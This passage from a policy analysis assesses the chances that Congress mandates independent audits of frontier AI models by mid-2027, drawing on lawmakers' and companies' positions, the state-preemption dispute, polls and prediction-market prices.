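The summer's incidents made Democrats more impatient. In mid-September some House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Two days after that report, Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia and Rep. Lori Trahan led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Neither appeal led to a vote on an audit bill.

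Ted Lieu of California is the most useful ally for audits in the new House leadership, which sets the chamber's agenda. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he is drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". It would let states go further than the federal standard, and he has said he would reject a bill that did not. His draft also adds to the many proposals already competing for support. For the lame-duck session he has been pushing his kill switch bill, which requires no audit.

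Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who will lead the two chambers, have been less specific. In the November statements that Lau and colleagues collected, Schumer promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership, but neither leader committed to an audit bill. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey has committed to mandatory examination, but by the government. On 17 November he said a central disagreement in AI policy was whether safeguards should be mandatory or voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He would probably prefer a private audit to a voluntary review, but he has argued that outside testers can't replace the government's.

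### Republicans and the new caucus

Several House Republicans have sponsored bills that would require outside examinations. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited the Hugging Face attack when the bill was introduced in July. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan. Mike Lawler has sponsored a bill for NSA testing, and Celeste Maloy wants outside reviewers to check developers' work. It isn't clear that any of them would vote for the others' bills.

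Obernolte has hesitated over Trahan's revision, but he evidently accepts audits in principle, since he was the lead sponsor of a bill with two separate independent examinations. Published accounts do not show whether he objects to the revision's treatment of state laws, its wider incident reporting or its new audits of recursive self-improvement. A compromise would be much easier if his objection were to the new audits.

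Most Republicans have not gone as far as these sponsors. In their two years controlling Congress, they have focused on supporting innovation rather than establishing safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Tom Cole was discussing spending bills when he talked about sending Trump only what he will sign, but many Republicans are likely to take the same view of AI.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched on 19 November, gives Republicans who want safeguards a place to organise. Its chairs are Beyer, George Whitesides of California and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026) called notable in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, given the White House's opposition to regulation. The founders promised in Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus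 Focused on AI* (2026) to champion AI safety legislation, and Whitesides said they were looking for "targeted" solutions. A compliance audit of a few companies would fit that description, but so would incident reporting or a kill switch.

The caucus will matter more for drafting an audit bill than for passing it, because its members are in the House and the bill needs Republican votes most in the Senate.

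A Utah primary suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI without losing his party's voters. In February the administration wrote to oppose Doug Fiefia's transparency bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But a state senate primary depends on many things, and a US senator has more to fear from Trump's opposition.

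### The AI companies

The most important industry endorsement of audits came from OpenAI on 15 September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington that the company supported the independent audits proposed in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third parties to assess developers' work. The same article reported that OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, which does not amount to support for the whole text.

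Lehane also spoke two months before Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive. Under the July bill, OpenAI would face one set of audit rules instead of several, and the revision would reduce that benefit. If OpenAI still backs the audit requirement under the revised terms, its support will be stronger evidence that the industry can accept a mandate.

Anthropic accepts compulsory evaluation too. Its draft bill would require it, and Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November went further. The company has promised to revise the draft's clause on state laws, which suggests it cares more about getting federal rules than about any particular form of preemption.

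The clearest public commitment from Google, Meta and xAI is the voluntary accord. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine. Signing the accord shows support for audits in principle, but it is not evidence of support for a statute. xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI Act.

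### Trade groups

Trade groups, which represent many companies that no audit bill would cover, have been less supportive of an audit mandate than OpenAI. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the June draft in general but asked for changes to its "aggressive auditing regime". Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told Roll Call that the audit and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The July bill addresses part of his concern by letting developers set security rules for auditors and redact published reports.

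CCIA has focused on the standards auditors would use. According to Keith, Schruers said on 1 December that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. International standards take years to write, so Congress would miss the June deadline by a wide margin if it waited for them, though a compliance audit would not need them.

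CCIA's main aim is a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It estimates the value of preemption, not the cost of audits, and a company that wants preemption badly enough could accept audits to get it.

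### Campaigners and policy groups

The FRONTIER Act won over several groups that had disliked the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because its clause preempting state laws was too broad. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group called the July bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Both versions included the audit requirement, so the group's change of mind was about state laws.

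Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from late July, shows that the bill had broad support but that many supporters still wanted changes. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill as "light-touch" and liked its single federal standard. AVERI, the audit institute that Miles Brundage founded, called it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. It would be hard to keep both supporters in the same coalition, because AVERI's change would delay the single standard that Hammond valued.

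Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks the bill is too weak in ways that more auditing would not fix. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that developers would weigh a dangerous model's risks and benefits themselves when deciding whether to release it. The objection has force, because a company could release a model that an auditor had reported as dangerous unless the government stepped in. ARI also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. In June it had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

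Other campaigners want measures other than audits. A group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development, the Associated Press reported. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for incident reports, liability rules, and a government power to stop models that pose catastrophic risks. Lau and colleagues' summary of its plan does not mention audits. These groups add to the pressure on Congress to act, but Congress could satisfy some of them without requiring an audit.

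### The dispute over state laws

The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws is the most likely reason a deal would fail. Supporters of preemption have tried several times to limit these laws, but none of their attempts has produced a statute.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption clause proposed for the annual defence act | Too little support |
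| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | States continued to pass AI laws |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework seeking a national standard | No statute |
| 4 June 2026 | Three-year block in the Great American AI Act draft | Sponsors replaced it with a narrower clause |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission | Still a proposal in late November |
| 23 July 2026 | Block on three kinds of state rule in the FRONTIER Act | Trahan is rewriting it |

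The 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium shows that almost nobody in the Senate would defend preemption with nothing in exchange. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without putting federal safety rules in their place, so a senator could vote against it and still support preemption in return for a federal audit. The bank UBS noted that the attempt five months later to pass preemption through the defence act also lacked support.

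Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A president can't repeal state laws, so he used Executive Order 14365 to pressure the states. The order required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge their AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

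Colorado retreated in May, when Governor Jared Polis replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a law based largely on notices. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. No court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department when Polis acted. The suits may have encouraged the change, though the timing alone does not prove it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that federal law overrides a state law even though Congress never explicitly said it should. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would make the final decision. If they accepted the FTC's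 theory, companies could escape some state laws without agreeing to a federal audit, and would have less reason to bargain. A rejection would make companies more dependent on Congress to override those laws.

State legislators from both parties have organised against preemption. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the House draft's three-year block on state laws. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures". The block covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. A company might have argued, for example, that a state rule on how chatbots interact with children regulated development because complying meant retraining the model.

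The July bill's narrower clause reduced that danger and comes close to what some state legislators want. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep authority over matters such as child safety and fraud. The July bill divides authority in roughly that way, but it would still prevent states from imposing stronger audits of catastrophic risk, and Lieu and other Democrats won't accept that.

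Trahan's floor would remove this objection because California could still require independent testing through training and deployment, as Newsom has recommended, even if the federal law required only a yearly compliance audit. The midterms have also given Democrats more state power to protect. They won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

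Making the federal standard a floor takes away most of what companies would gain from the bill. A floor displaces only weaker state laws, which usually cost companies the least. A developer would have to undergo the federal audit and still comply with any stronger rule a state might pass. Republicans who want one national standard, as the White House does, would get a new federal regulation without the uniformity that was supposed to justify it.

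Congress could compromise by keeping state audit laws in force until the federal audits begin, as AVERI suggested, or by letting the preemption expire after a few years. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argued at the December panel that if Congress matched the strongest state protections, the federal law would become the common standard and courts could settle direct conflicts. That might satisfy Democrats and still give companies fairly uniform rules, but the rules would be stricter than most of the industry wants. Schruers said at the same panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", which leaves CCIA some room to accept such a deal.

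### What the polls measure

Polls show widespread concern about AI but measure support for audits only indirectly. In an AP-NORC survey in September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". Someone who holds that view might want audits, a complete halt, or fewer data centres. The Associated Press article reporting the figure gives neither the sample size nor the full question.

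The midterm exit poll has a similar limit. According to Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which suggests that much of the concern was local. Members of Congress can now answer part of that concern by pointing to the electricity rules in the permitting act.

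Fiefia said in December that public support for mandatory audits seemed strong. He is probably right that most people would tell a pollster they support audits, since few object to independent safety checks in other industries. Public concern makes it politically risky for members of Congress to oppose every AI safety bill, particularly after another incident, but it puts much less pressure on them to choose audits over incident reports or a kill switch.

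### The case that a deal is near

A modest statute would require little more of the accord's signatories than they have already promised, and they would have a reason to want competitors that never signed to face the same duty. Trump could call the law a permanent version of his accord, much as he shared credit with Democrats for the permitting act.

Political conditions for a mandate are also better than they were a year ago. OpenAI and Anthropic accept compulsory outside assessment, a detailed bill exists, and Democrats will control the committees. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that even people in the "let it rip" camp now recognise that their position is untenable. He expects it to "break dramatically" once it breaks. He is campaigning for that outcome, but another attack like the one on Hugging Face could prove him right.

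### The case that it is not

The accord also gives Trump a reason to refuse, and he has said nothing since the election to suggest that he thinks a statute would improve on it.

Supporters of mandatory audits are also becoming more divided. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and Democrats have since added more. Trahan's revision may win votes in her own party but lose her main Republican partner. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but thought passing such a law still looked like "a pretty heavy lift".

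The speakers at the December panel disagreed about preemption but shared his caution. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

This case is stronger for a deadline of June 2027, because the two sides would have to settle the preemption dispute in a few months after failing to settle it in more than a year. The panel's doubts apply less to a short compliance-audit clause inside a larger bill, which could avoid the dispute by leaving state laws alone. But the clause would give companies nothing in return, so Trump and at least four Republican senators would have to accept a new duty on the industry without the national standard they have been asking for.

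## What forecasters and prediction markets say

Forecasters have been estimating the chances of federal AI legislation for more than a year, but apparently not for this exact question. A search of Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site found no public question about mandatory independent evaluation with a deadline of 30 June 2027, although one may exist. The nearest questions have different criteria or closing dates, and their latest available prices are from July 2026 or earlier.

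Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events for real money. A contract usually pays $1 if the event happens, so traders read a price of 9 cents as a 9 per cent chance. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without betting, and Manifold's traders use play money.

### What would settle each question

Polymarket's question is whether an "AI safety bill" will become law before 2027, but a law counts only if it bans the creation or release of particular systems, limits how developers train them, limits how people use them, or requires human oversight. A law that required only compliance audits would do none of these. A bill like Gottheimer and Lawler's, which would hold back a model until the National Security Agency had reviewed it, arguably bans release and might count. A law that stopped chatbots from discussing certain subjects with children could also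 resolve the question to Yes, even if no outsider examined a model.

A borderline law could lead to a dispute over the market's outcome. According to ClearMarket, Polymarket settles the question through UMA, a system in which a proposed answer stands unless someone challenges it. Holders of UMA's digital token vote on answers that remain in dispute.

Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows that Kalshi's list is similar. Kalshi's list leaves out human oversight and adds limits on Americans' use of language models from other countries and on sales of American models abroad. The chip export bills that Congress may attach to this winter's defence act should not count, because they restrict hardware. If Kalshi's price jumps when that act passes, traders may have misread the rule.

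Metaculus has a closer question, on an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026. Its resolution rule, which Mantic reproduces, covers any new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI. Requiring an independent safety evaluation would count, and requiring a compliance audit probably would too. But requiring companies to report incidents or test their own models would also count, and the president could impose either requirement by executive order.

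Trump's June order did not settle that question. On 26 July, Metaculus still listed it as open, at 21 per cent, and gave the "watered down EO" as a reason for lower odds. The order's reviews are voluntary, but a later order could be stricter. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists a project to add independent assessment to Executive Order 14409, which covers frontier AI. If Trump issued an order before the end of December making such assessments compulsory, the Metaculus question would resolve Yes.

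Another Metaculus question asks whether a law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. It does not require an outside evaluator. A third, on compulsory catastrophic-risk evaluation by accredited bodies, is close to the strict reading but runs until 2035. An assessment by one of the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs would probably count there, but an Illinois-style audit would not. Metaculus forecasters also put the chance that a developer would release a frontier model in 2029 without third-party evaluations at 75 per cent. This could happen even if Congress passed a mandate by June 2027, since the mandate might not yet be in force or the model might come from abroad, but the forecast suggests that few of them expect outside evaluation to become universal soon.

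The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on tax breaks for companies that pass a security audit has the least bearing on a mandate, because a tax break would not require companies to be audited and a British law alone could settle the question Yes. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the crowd's estimate at 20 per cent in February 2026. Forecasters can no longer update it because the site had become a read-only archive by late August, according to a notice on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. Congress pass a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing* (2022).

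The most closely worded question, on Manifold, is whether the US will have a policy by 2028 that requires both safety testing of frontier models and independent audits. Only six people had traded on it by December 2025.

| Question | Deadline | Latest available probability | Participation | Would an independent audit law produce a Yes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, AI safety bill | 31 December 2026 | 9%, 3 June 2026 | $99,437 traded | Only if it also banned or restricted AI systems, or required human oversight |
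| Kalshi, AI regulation | 1 January 2027 | 17%, 3 June 2026 | $31 traded in the previous day | Only if it also banned or restricted AI systems |
| Metaculus, safety statute or order | 31 December 2026 | 21%, 26 July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Yes for a safety evaluation, probably for a compliance audit |
| Metaculus, mandated safety checks | Before 20 January 2029 | 35%, 5 June 2026 | 167 forecasters | Yes for a safety evaluation, arguably for a compliance audit |
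| Metaculus, evaluation by accredited bodies | Before 2035 | 45%, 5 June 2026 | 34 forecasters | Only if accredited bodies evaluated catastrophic risk |
| RAND, tax break for audited models | Before 1 January 2029 | 20%, 2 February 2026 | Not given | No |
| Manifold, testing and audits | 2028 | 82%, 16 December 2025 | 6 traders, play money | Only if it required both |

### How little money moves a price

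Polymarket's price for the United States enacting an AI safety bill before 2027 fell from 28 per cent to 9 per cent in three weeks. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* listed 28 per cent on 14 May, with $98,173 traded since the market opened. Two records from 18 May on the tracking site Orrery conflict. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gave 30 per cent and no trades in the previous 24 hours, while *The market moved* recorded a drop to 23 per cent within a day, on what appears to be $151.51 of trading. ClearMarket recorded 9 per cent on 3 June, when the total traded was only $1,264 higher than on 14 May. Eight days later, Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gave a lower total, $96,465. The sources may count trades differently, so the $1,264 increase is approximate.

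Trump's order may explain part of the fall, since he signed it the day before the price stood at 9 per cent. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act draft a day later, too late to have contributed. With so little trading, though, one or two sellers may have moved the price.

A prediction market's displayed price can be misleading even when nobody trades. If the highest offer to buy a contract is 20 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 50 cents, a site that shows the midpoint will display 35 per cent, although no one has agreed to trade at 35 cents. Someone who thinks 35 per cent is much too high can sell only at 20 cents, so the displayed figure may stay wrong for weeks.

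Very low prices can stay a few points too high. If a contract costs 4 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 1 per cent, betting against it means tying up 96 cents until the deadline to earn 4 cents, and many people would rather put the money elsewhere.

*Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, as noting that people generally regard the price in a liquid market as the market's estimate of the odds. A market is liquid when it has enough buyers and sellers that an ordinary trade barely moves the price. Polymarket's AI question was not liquid, and prices in busier markets can also be wrong. HR NEWS also describes a study by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, of Kalshi's odds in 645 primary elections. In the competitive races, underdogs won roughly 30 per cent more often than the odds implied. This is one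 analysis from an advocacy group, and elections are a different kind of event, but it is a reason not to treat even a well-traded price as exact.

Manifold's numbers are less reliable. In mid-December 2025 its traders gave a 34 per cent chance that a national law requiring safety evaluation or licensing would be in force before 1 January 2026, with about two weeks left and no such bill near passage. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US imposing*, in which four people had traded, also had 69 per cent for a law before 2029 and 66 per cent for one before 2030. These figures are inconsistent, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. The 82 per cent for testing and audits comes from a market nearly as small, so it deserves almost no weight, even though that market's wording fits the question well.

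Metaculus has far more forecasters, and its figures deserve more weight, but they also change. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) reports that the site's question on mandated safety checks was at 35 per cent in September 2025. It was at 25 per cent a month later, according to a question page by the user sandman (2025), and back at 35 per cent by June 2026.

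### What happened to the 2025 questions

Forecasters were right that Congress would not regulate AI broadly in 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* counted any binding federal law aimed specifically at AI, so an enforceable audit mandate would have qualified. The crowd's final forecast gave such a law a 1 per cent chance, and the answer was No. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, Polymarket's version of the question for that year also ended in No.

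In September 2025, 126 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a federal bill on AI regulation passing by the end of the year at 5 per cent. The final forecast of 1 per cent is less informative, because by late December it took little skill to see that no bill was about to pass.

The 2025 contracts also show that a law about AI may not count as AI regulation. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May, but Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, a contract on limits to language models, was still trading at 1 cent in December. The act had evidently not triggered a payout.

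### From these prices to 30 June 2027

Any statute that qualifies on the strict reading by June 2027 would also count as a mandated safety check before January 2029, so a consistent forecaster can't give the first a higher probability than the second. As of June 2026, the forecast for the second was 35 per cent, which is therefore the upper limit for the first. The Polymarket and Kalshi prices don't set an upper limit, because an audit law might not count under their contracts and both contracts expire six months too early.

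The 35 per cent needs adjusting for time before it is much use. Suppose the chance of a Yes is the same in every week between 5 June 2026 and 20 January 2029, a period of 960 days. From 5 December 2026 to 30 June 2027 is 207 days, and the chance for that shorter period, if nothing has happened before it starts, is:

1 − 0.65^(207/960) = 0.089, or about 9 per cent.

That figure still includes regulations, executive orders and laws that let companies test themselves. If half of the probability of a Yes comes from acts of Congress, and two-thirds of those laws would require some independent audit, the chance on the broad reading is about 3 per cent. If only half of the laws would require an independent safety evaluation, the chance on the strict reading is about 2 per cent. These shares are judgements, and no forecaster has published estimates of them.

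Assuming a steady rate probably makes these figures too high for a statute, because Congress passes few of its laws in the first six months of a term. But the 35 per cent figure predates the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's support for audits and the Democratic victories. If those events doubled the chance, it would be about 6 per cent under the broad reading. That is close to the middle of the range that the history of comparable laws suggests, but the agreement is weak confirmation because forecasters know that history too.

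The Metaculus question for 2026 would give a much higher answer by the same method. Its forecasters saw a 21 per cent chance in the five months left after 26 July, which at a steady rate would be about 27 per cent over 207 days. That is hard to reconcile with the longer question's 35 per cent for the whole period to January 2029. The 2026 question's broader criteria explain some of the gap, because an order requiring incident reports would meet them but might not count as a safety check under the longer question. Some forecasters may also not have updated their answers. The longer question is the better guide because its wording is closer to an evaluation mandate.

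### After September and the election

No known prices for these AI questions date from after the September calls for regulation or the November election, so how far they moved is unknown. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A week later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Any traders who raised their estimates for 2026 after OpenAI's email soon had a reason to lower them. The election should have raised the odds on questions that run to 2029 or later, because they cover the new Congress, but had little effect on those that expire this month.

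Kalshi did have September prices for another contested bill with the same deadline, the CLARITY Act, which would regulate cryptocurrency markets. The bill had passed the House and had Trump's backing, but on 15 September it fell about ten votes short of the sixty it needed in the Senate. Two days later, traders gave it an 11 per cent chance of becoming law before 1 July 2027, according to *CLARITY Act Fail* (Frances, 2026). They gave it a 25 per cent chance of becoming law before 1 October, which shows that moving a summer deadline by three months can more than double a forecast.

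An audit bill has neither House passage nor the president's support, so on those grounds its chance should be below 11 per cent. That figure is not a strict ceiling, because Senate Democrats helped to block the crypto bill, whereas the incoming Democratic majorities broadly favour binding AI rules. But Frances reports that the crypto contract running to the end of 2027 fell from near 60 per cent in early September to 27 per cent after the vote. Traders had evidently overestimated how many senators would vote for a bill the president wanted, and an audit bill would need sixty votes without his help.
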